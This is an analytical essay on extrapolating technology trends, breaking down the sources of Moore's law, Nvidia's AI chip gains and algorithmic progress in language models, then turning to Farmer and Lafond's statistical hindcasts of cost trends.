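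Moore also checked whether anyone could make such a chip. With the precision that factories already had, a transistor fitted into a square two thousandths of an inch wide. That allows 500 components per inch, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. The silicon wafers of the time were an inch or more across. Defects ruined too many large chips, but Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to reducing them and thought the industry could do it without new research, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed."

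The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components. In an interview quoted in the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead*, Moore said that the decade had brought nine doublings instead of ten. But the industry had not followed the route he sketched. According to the trend in chip area that he published in 1975, the largest chips that year covered only about 0.035 square inches, a seventh of the area he had allowed, and their components were packed nearly four times as densely. This is only partly a case of growth from unforeseen sources, because Moore had named a source that could have been enough, although engineers found better ones.

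### The breakdown of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked where the growth since 1959 had come from. Sixteen annual doublings make a factor of about 65,000, and he split it into three parts:

1. Chips had become larger. The area of the most complex ones had grown about 20-fold.
2. Lines and the spaces between them had become finer, which let about 32 times as many components fit into the same area. As a rough check, line widths fell from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and a fivefold reduction in both directions gives 25-fold.
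3. Together these explain a factor of 20 × 32 = 640. Dividing 65,000 by 640 leaves about 100, which he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness".

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space. Early chips gave much of their area to wiring and to the gaps that kept neighbouring components electrically separate, and designers learned to shrink both. Moore estimated this contribution as whatever growth the other two sources didn't explain, so any error in the other figures changes the estimate. If he had started from the 32,000 components of the real chip instead of the 65,000 on the line, his figure for cleverness would have been about 50.

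Factors multiply, which makes it hard to see how much each one matters. Doublings add up, so the table converts the factors into doublings.

| Source, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Doubling time from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 1 year |

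Moore then asked how much more each source could contribute. He thought chips could keep growing, because defects were not a fundamental limit and companies would keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. Lines could keep shrinking too. Experimental transistors smaller than a micrometre already worked, so he saw no basic problem until lines and spaces were about a micrometre wide. That left room for at least as much progress as in the previous fifteen years.

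Moore, however, expected cleverness to contribute another factor of four at most. The most complex device on his chart was a memory made from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as small packets of charge and pass them along a row of electrodes. Because the electrodes sit side by side and need no separate contacts, there was hardly any empty space left to remove.

The other two sources alone give 640-fold growth in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years, a little faster than the two years he forecast. He expected annual doubling to continue for a while first, and his numbers are consistent with that. Cleverness had to supply about 0.42 doublings a year to keep the total doubling annually, so at that rate the remaining factor of four would last just under five years.

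### Why the slowdown came early

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) gave a simpler reason for the delay. He knew that Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory nearly ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one, and these would have kept the industry on the old curve. But alpha particles from the packaging released charge in the silicon, which could destroy a stored bit, so Intel never sold the new CCDs as memories. They were, however, useful for studying the radiation problem.

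The new rate was close to what the breakdown implied. In 1995 Moore expected 64-megabit memory chips to go on sale that year or the next. Such a chip has about 67 million memory cells, each with a transistor. That is 11 doublings from the 32,000 components of 1975, or one every 1.8 years. Moore thought he should have trusted his data and drawn the steeper line, starting immediately. Both sources he had kept continued at nearly their old rates for twenty years, although chip area grew slightly more slowly.

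Moore did not assume that an unknown source would replace the one that was running out. The strong claim, applied in 1975, would have kept the annual doubling and predicted about 34 billion components by 1995, some 500 times too many. The weak claim did fine, since growth continued. (People later used the name "Moore's law" for both rates, which is one of the redefinitions Mollick complained about.)

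The method works only if the forecaster is right about which source will fail. Moore used it again in a 1990s interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*. If engineers could no longer shrink features, he said, only larger chips would be left, and the number of transistors would double every four or five years. He expected to depend on "the return of cleverness". The arithmetic is reasonable, because larger chips alone had given a doubling every 3.7 years. But memory chips stopped getting larger while their cells were still shrinking, so the source he expected to remain ran out first.

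### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a similar breakdown for AI chips. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performed 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion. These are Nvidia's own figures for peak speed, and they count a 32-bit operation in 2012 the same as an 8-bit or 4-bit operation later.

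| Source | Factor, K20X to H100 | Factor, K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon per processor | none | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Increase in peak speed | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The products match the increases in speed well, but individual factors could still be wrong, because an error in one could cancel an error in another.

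Dally's slides give enough detail to check the factor of 12.5 for complex instructions. Before a processor can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. On a GPU this preparation takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A simple instruction then uses 1.5 picojoules for one multiplication and one addition, so about 95% of the energy goes to preparation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds the results. It does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 picojoules of preparation. Including preparation, the energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, or about 14-fold, which is close to Dally's figure.

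The factor for number formats is harder to confirm. In his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explains that a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. He counts a factor of four for going from 32 bits to 16, another four for going to 8, and "almost 4x" for going to 4. Those steps multiply to almost 64, but he gives the total as 32.

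On actual chips, halving the number of bits only doubles the speed. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, both without sparsity. One likely reason is that the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits. The Next Platform, a trade publication, counted each halving as a doubling and split the same thousandfold gain into factors of 4 from lower precision, 2.5 from manufacturing process and clock speed, and 100 from architecture. This count makes number formats one of the smaller sources of the gain instead of the largest.

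Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a neural network learns) to zero, then retrain the network to make up for lost accuracy. The chip skips the zeroed weights, which doubles its peak speed, but only for models prepared this way.

The small factor for the manufacturing process also depends on how one counts. Dally credits the process only with the improvement in performance per watt. But between the 28-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations, transistors per square millimetre on Nvidia's large chips rose about 7.5-fold, and designers needed those transistors to build the circuits for complex instructions. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model, which gives smaller transistors a much larger role, covers only 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out most of what Dally counts as simpler formats and complex instructions. Dally's factors aren't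 independent, and this matters for a forecast. If transistors had stopped shrinking in 2012, Nvidia would probably have lost part of the gain from complex instructions as well as the process's factor of 2.5.

Growth is much slower for customers who can't use the simpler formats. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend implies a 63-fold gain per decade in 32-bit operations.

The same problem affects Dally's account of AI training. In the lecture he says that the computation used to train a leading model rose about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. He credits a factor of 5,000 to better chips and a factor of 2,000 to using many at once. He also says that everybody trained in 16-bit arithmetic when Nvidia added support for it in about 2015. If the leading models of 2024 still used 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, a chip like the H100 gave them only about 250 times the speed of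 the K20X. The remaining factor of 40,000 would then have come from more chips and longer runs, which mostly take money.

### Which of Nvidia's gains could happen again

Complex instructions can add little more efficiency. In the lecture, Dally puts the overhead of Nvidia's current chips at about 11%. Removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient, however many new instructions engineers invent. Moore faced a similar limit with empty space on a chip, because designers who have removed nearly all of it cannot remove much more.

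Number formats have more room for improvement, but they are also near their limit. Three halvings took them from 32 bits to 4, and two more would leave a single bit, which can represent only two values. If each halving doubles the speed, that gives another factor of four. If each gives a fourfold gain, as for multiplication alone, the factor is 16. Dally points out that one bit is not a strict limit on storage, because arithmetic coding can use less than one bit per number on average. If 90% of a network's weights were zero and the rest shared one other value, about 0.47 bits per weight would be enough. But a chip would have to decode the weights before using them, which takes circuits and energy.

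Loss of accuracy may stop the shrinking sooner. Nvidia's 4-bit format works partly because each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the real size to 4.5 bits per number. The format also cuts off extreme values to represent the common ones more precisely. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. When an audience member doubted that such gains could continue for another decade, he conceded that the easy ones were gone but thought there was still room for "a bunch of doublings".

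The other sources have no such obvious limit, but they are slower or more expensive. Improvements in the manufacturing process gave a factor of three in 12 years, or one doubling every 7.6 years, and Dally expects diminishing returns. Sparsity could give more if networks still worked with fewer than half of their weights. Nvidia could also join more pieces of silicon, but each one adds cost and uses more power. Dally said of the B200 that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two pieces as one processor. Partly because the second piece adds to power use as well as speed, the 2024 slides show energy efficiency rising only 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold.

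We can forecast gains in Nvidia's chips the way Moore did in 1975. Suppose that over the next 12 years the manufacturing process gives another factor of 3, number formats 4, instructions 1.12, sparsity 2 and additional silicon 2. Together they give a factor of about 54, or one doubling every 2.1 years, compared with one a year in the past. If number formats give a factor of 16 instead, the doubling time is 1.5 years. These inputs are guesses, and the forecast includes no new sources. But someone who expects another 5,000-fold gain has to identify a source for the missing factor of 23 to 93, or give a reason to expect an unknown one.

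The future gains Dally listed in 2024 were also modest by past standards. He expected about a tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He didn't call this a maximum, but it equals only about four years of efficiency improvement at the past rate. He also expected a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient AI models, which would not be a hardware gain. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that Dally is confident the fast growth will continue. Dally knows the laboratory's plans better than outsiders do, but he works for the company that sells the chips.

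### Thousands of small innovations

By contrast, Jim Keller, who has designed processors at AMD, Apple and Tesla, says that Moore's law rests on thousands of innovations, in an interview summarised in High Scalability's *Moore's Law is not Ending Soon and the Reason May Surprise You*. He says each one improves quickly at first and then gives diminishing returns, but new ones keep starting, and their combined effect has been exponential. An expert who works on one innovation sees it flatten and announces the end of Moore's law, while other people are already working on something else.

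This would explain why experts have so often predicted the end too early, and the statistics behind it are sound. Suppose a decade's growth depends on n independent projects of equal size, each with a 50% chance of success, and would total 20 doublings if they all succeeded. The expected growth is 10 doublings whatever n is. With four projects, the standard deviation is 5 doublings, so a decade with 5 or 15 would be unsurprising. With 1,000 projects, it is only 0.3, so a forecaster could predict the total closely without knowing which projects will succeed.

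However, the projects may not be independent. Hundreds of inventions probably contributed to Moore's "cleverness", but they all worked by saving space on the chip, so they all stopped helping once there was no space left to save. Many separate improvements to processors similarly relied on falling voltages. We therefore have to consider what each innovation uses up as well as how many innovations there are.

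Keller also argues from physics that transistors can still shrink a great deal. He says a modern transistor measures about 1,000 atoms in each direction and that one can imagine 10, which would make it a million times smaller by volume. The number of transistors that fit on a flat chip depends on their area, which would shrink 10,000-fold, allowing about 13 doublings of that number. To get the full million, manufacturers would have to stack transistors in layers spaced as closely as the transistors within each layer.

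If growth comes from thousands of independent sources, as Keller holds, it should hardly change when a major one runs out, whereas if it comes from only a few, it should slow by roughly the lost source's share. In 1975 cleverness accounted for about 42% of the doublings, and when it ran out the doubling time rose from one year to nearly two, as its share had implied. The end of falling voltages also slowed single processors sharply. Both cases count against Keller. Lithography fits his account better, because a series of improvements to lenses, films and masks kept 193-nanometre light usable far past the point where experts expected it to fail.

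Some of Nvidia's gains came from a few large changes, and others probably came from many small ones. Peak speed rose fivefold from the H100 to the B200. The 4-bit format doubled it and the second piece of silicon doubled it again, which leaves only a factor of 1.25 for everything else. But peak speed is the measure that a few large design decisions are most likely to change. Dally also reports that six months of software tuning made the same H100 chips 2.5 to 3 times as fast on standard training tests, and such tuning usually consists of many small changes.

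A better test would list the improvements behind a decade of growth, with the number of doublings from each, and group those that depend on the same limited resource. If the three largest groups supplied most of the doublings, a forecaster should examine how much more improvement each can supply, as Moore did. If no group supplied more than a few per cent, the past rate would be a better guide. Even then, growth stays exponential only while people keep starting new innovations as often as before and those innovations bring gains as large. If people started half as many, the curve could stay just as smooth while the doubling time lengthened from two years to four.

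## Where past algorithmic gains came from

The hardware gains in Moore's and Dally's breakdowns each drew on something engineers could use up, such as empty space on a chip or bits in a number. Software has no physical dimension to shrink, and a single discovery can speed up a program more than decades of better chips. The optimists' argument could therefore be stronger for algorithms, because they face no obvious limit, or weaker, because lucky discoveries may not come at a steady rate.

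### Counting the computation saved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation an old and a new method need to reach the same result. The maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, is a simple example. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. The obvious method tries every start and end point and adds up everything in between, which takes about n³ steps.

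*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) recounts the history of one problem, finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution that takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he had cut this to n², and another researcher had cut it to n log n. In 1982 Kadane found a method that needs only about n steps. It goes through the list once and, at each number, keeps the larger of that number alone and that number added to the best sum ending just before it. The answer is the largest of the sums it keeps.

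For a list of a million numbers, the work fell from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take 32 years to run the first method and a thousandth of a second to run the last. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this trillionfold gain with a hardware gain of about 30,000-fold over 30 years. The algorithmic gain grows with the length of the list, and for a thousand numbers it is only a millionfold.

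### Problems with a proven minimum

Nobody has improved on n steps since 1982, and nobody can, because every correct algorithm has to read all n numbers. If it skipped one, that number might be large enough to change the answer. This kind of proof is called a lower bound, and it covers even methods that nobody has thought of yet. The expectation of no further gain here therefore rests on a proof, not just on the fact that nobody has found a better method. Better programming can still reduce the work by a constant factor, but the work will always grow at least in proportion to n.

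Sorting has a less obvious bound. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and an algorithm that sorts by comparing pairs has to find out which. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The algorithm therefore needs

k ≥ log₂(n!)

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 19.0 million, so no future discovery can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 2.5%.

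Like limits in physics, these bounds hold only under their assumptions. Counting sort avoids the second bound by counting how often each value occurs instead of comparing items, which works well when the items are whole numbers from a small range. Approximate methods can also avoid bounds that apply to exact answers. For many important problems, the best known method is far from any proven minimum. For example, nobody has shown that finding the shortest route through a set of cities must take exponential time, although every known exact method does in the worst case.

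Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to train a language model either. Forecasters have to rely on the record.

### Records of older algorithms

Grace (2013), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for measurements of progress in six fields: chess and Go programs, SAT solvers (which check whether a logical formula can be true), factoring large numbers, simulating physical systems, mixed integer programming, and several kinds of machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, and that they tended to come in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve.

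The six fields are a small, non-random sample. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes that mixed integer programming drew attention because it had improved, and that other optimisation problems had a less consistent record.

In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?*, Robin Hanson suggests that hardware and algorithms improve at such similar rates because researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need computers to explore them, so better hardware leads to better software. If he is right, algorithms could not take over as the source of growth when hardware slows.

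Better software and better hardware also contributed about equally to twenty years of progress in SAT solving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems.

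But the rate of improvement can change a lot within one field. Ho and colleagues also cite two studies of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Better software made it over 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995, a doubling every 0.7 years, but only nine times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, a doubling every six years. The studies used different test problems, and in the later period the bigger advance was in solving problems that had been out of reach, so the real slowdown may be smaller. Even so, a forecaster in 1995 who projected the past rate forward would have been badly wrong.

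Sherry and Thompson avoided selecting for successful fields by starting from 57 textbooks. They listed the problems that the textbook writers considered important and searched over 1,137 research papers for improvements. This gave 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. They counted only exact methods, and only improvements that reduce how fast the work grows with problem size in the worst case. For hardware they used the SPEC integer benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

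About half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because problems that once took exponential time no longer did. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the yearly rates.

| Size of the problem | Families that outpaced hardware | Median improvement per year | Median doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
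| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

These yearly rates are averages over long periods in which usually nothing happened. The families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm. In 1971, for example, the time needed to find the best arrangement of a search tree went from exponential to n³ and then to n log n, and no exact method has done better since. Algorithms that needed n² steps had a 0.5% chance per year of being improved to n steps, which implies an average wait of 200 years.

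Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this happened because some algorithms were already optimal, the easy discoveries had been made, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

Sherry and Thompson found that improvements are large and infrequent, while Grace found smooth curves, but the two studies counted different things. Grace looked mainly at how well working programs performed, and many small changes can improve a chess program. Sherry and Thompson left out any change that only made a program faster by a constant factor.

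### A threefold gain a year for language models

In machine learning, the fixed result is usually a level of accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They estimated that the gain doubled every 16 months. How much algorithms seem to have contributed depends on the target. Their contribution seems small if early models can reach the target just by using more computation, but algorithms seem to explain almost everything if the target is so hard that early models might never reach it.

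Ho and colleagues tried to avoid depending on one target by fitting a statistical model to many results at once:

1. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with test results on standard collections of text. The result they used was the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next.
2. They assumed that loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters N (the numbers it learns) and more training data D.
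3. They let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date:

loss = A/(effective N)^α + B/(effective D)^β

4. They found the growth rates that fit best and combined them. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so if effective N and effective D each double every 16.8 months, effective compute doubles every 8.4.

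Their estimate was a doubling time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year from updated data.

This result cannot show that progress was steady, because Ho and colleagues assumed a constant exponential rate in step 3. They also tried versions in which new methods change how quickly loss falls with scale. These fitted the data almost as well, so it is hard to tell from the data whether there was a steady stream of improvements or a change in slope.

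The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill shows in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most computation, some of the gain from their methods is attributed to computation, and the estimate is too low. If they use the least computation, the estimate is too high. Ho accepts in his essay that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

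### Two innovations behind most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the gain that Ho and colleagues had measured, which they put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They started with small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time, retrained the model, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

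The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from moving to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. Even including generous estimates from other studies for improvements the experiments did not cover, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one word at a time. They trained both types at many sizes and fitted a curve to each, where C is the number of training operations and 1.9 is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable:

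transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that its advantage grows with computation, C, in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. A discovery made in 2017 can therefore look like continuing algorithmic progress in 2023 because developers train larger models.

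In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected an earlier rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, a second innovation that also mattered more at large scale. The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown of the gains at 2023 computing budgets, converted into doublings as for Moore's chips.

| Source, 2012–2023 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
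| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first row is the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues could run only small experiments, and they extended the curves by about five powers of ten beyond their largest LSTM. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. But in all these variations, the two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain.

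If the breakdown is roughly right, the measured rate depends on which method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice as high.

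The rate of algorithmic gain also depends on hardware and money. Computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and without that growth most of the measured algorithmic gain would stop. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by today's standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have given a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in a decade. The usual calculation of effective compute doesn't account for this dependence.

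### The part played by data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data, but Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the improvement. He compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its test scores. He thinks Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

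In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer data and newer training recipes in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

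Again, the gains did not simply multiply. The product of the two factors is 44, but the newest recipe and data together gave only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is far below threefold a year, including that their models were too small to benefit fully from scale-dependent methods. They also think that careful filtering matters less for large models, and that many new recipes were useful mainly because they let developers train large models without training breaking down. Their split between data and recipes may therefore not hold for frontier models.

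### Newer estimates and what they measure

Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The paper's main estimate from this scale, according to Epoch AI, is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold across families of models. Two other methods applied to the same data gave 10- and 20-fold a year.

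MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less computation other developers need each year to match an existing capability. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training computation used to reach that score by each date. From 2023 to 2025, the median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

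The individual trends ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the post's author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The author expected a 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

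Catching up to the frontier can be much faster than advancing it, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability using about 3% of the training computation. That counts as a more than 30-fold gain in catching up, but it does not help anyone build the first model at a new level of capability, because the large model has to exist already.

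Estimates that agree may be measuring different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, all of gains of about three- or fourfold a year. The one from *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running models, while the one from Ho and colleagues is for the cost of training them.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
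|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 27 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | capability across benchmarks | 6 | 216 |
| MIRI, median | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | about 4,100 |
| MIRI, weighted average | catching up, 2023–2025 | about 60 | about 216,000 |

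Algorithmic progress has no single "past rate", so the strong claim means little until its defender picks a measure. If training efficiency improves threefold a year from now on, that would be a marked slowdown from the sixfold estimate but an acceleration from the 2.1-fold estimate. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

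### One large discovery or many small ones

In the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer alone supplied nearly three-quarters of the doublings. That makes the trend harder to project than if the gains had come from thousands of small innovations, as Keller describes. Suppose discoveries as large as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every eleven years. The chance of none in the next ten years is then e^(−10/11), or 40%, and the chance of two or more is 23%. The eleven-year average is itself a guess, because it comes from a single event.

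As long as developers train larger models, efficiency measured against LSTMs could keep growing even in a decade without such a discovery. Someone could then report that algorithmic progress had continued at its old rate, even though the best available method had not changed.

Some evidence points to new sources of gains since 2023. Ho's essay cites an estimate that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, gave an early gain of about tenfold on some benchmarks. It also notes that AI systems improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this more easily than the transformer's growing advantage does. This evidence supports the weak claim, since anyone who thought the transformer's benefits were running out would have been wrong to expect progress to stop. It doesn't establish a rate, because the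 tenfold gain is again one large step.

Better data may be closer to what Keller describes, with many small improvements in how developers collect and filter text. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and they point out that filtering a fixed stock of text can improve it only so much. Moore's "cleverness" reached a similar limit once many separate inventions had used up the same empty space. Developers can add artificial text or pay experts to write more, but Patel and Han did not test how much either helps.

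## Tests of trend extrapolation across many technologies

Forecasters who don't know the sources of past gains can't break those gains down by source, but they can still check how well simple extrapolation would have worked in other technologies. The usual test is a hindcast, a forecast made with only the data available at a past date and then compared with what happened. Unlike rules based on duration alone, a hindcast takes account of how fast and how irregularly a technology improved.

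Cost trends differ enormously, even among ways of generating electricity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no clear trend. The cost of US nuclear power has generally risen, by a factor of two or three. The price of solar panels fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could reasonably ask how anyone knows that coal won't become cheap over the next 20 years while solar becomes expensive again.

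### Cost as a random walk with drift

To answer the sceptic, Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar modules, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K, which measures how irregular the yearly changes are.

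In the random walk model, shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage raises a product's price by 15% one year, later falls start from the higher price. Fitting a straight line through the whole record instead assumes that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

Their hindcasts worked as follows:

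1. Choose a past year and take the m yearly changes in cost before it. They mostly used m = 5.
2. Average those changes to estimate the drift.
3. Start from the cost in the chosen year and extend it at that drift for τ years.
4. Compare the result with the real cost τ years later.
5. Repeat this for every possible starting year and for every horizon up to 20 years.

This gave them 6,391 forecasts. If the model is right and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost is

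K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so τ years add K²τ, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error recurs in each of the τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the record.

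If K = 0.1 and m = 20, the variance ten years ahead is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, and the standard deviation is 0.39. Since e^0.39 is about 1.5, roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. Twenty years ahead, the factor is 1.9.

| Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m | One standard deviation, as a factor | The same with autocorrelation of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
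| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 120 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The last column allows for autocorrelation, which means that if cost falls unusually fast one year, it tends to do so the next year too. Such shocks cancel out less than independent ones would, so cost tends to end up further from the forecast. They also make the estimated drift less reliable, because a few good years in a row look like a faster trend. Farmer and Lafond measure autocorrelation with a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. For long records and distant horizons, autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the forecast error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63 that is 1.9, which makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

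This model includes the strong claim because it assumes that the drift never changes. Dividing the standard deviation by τ gives the uncertainty in the average yearly rate, K√(1/τ + 1/m), which shrinks as the horizon gets longer. A forecaster who trusts the model should therefore be more confident about the average rate over 40 years than over ten. That would be strange for a technology that might be approaching a limit, so it is important to check whether real errors grew as the formula predicts.

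### How large the errors were

The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted pace, but the version with independent shocks underestimated the mean squared error by roughly a factor of two. Setting θ to 0.63 gave a good match at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, so the match is less impressive than a prediction made in advance, although one number had to fit 20 horizons. Estimates from the individual records were lower, around 0.25, but their tests rejected that value. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, because most of the records are too short.

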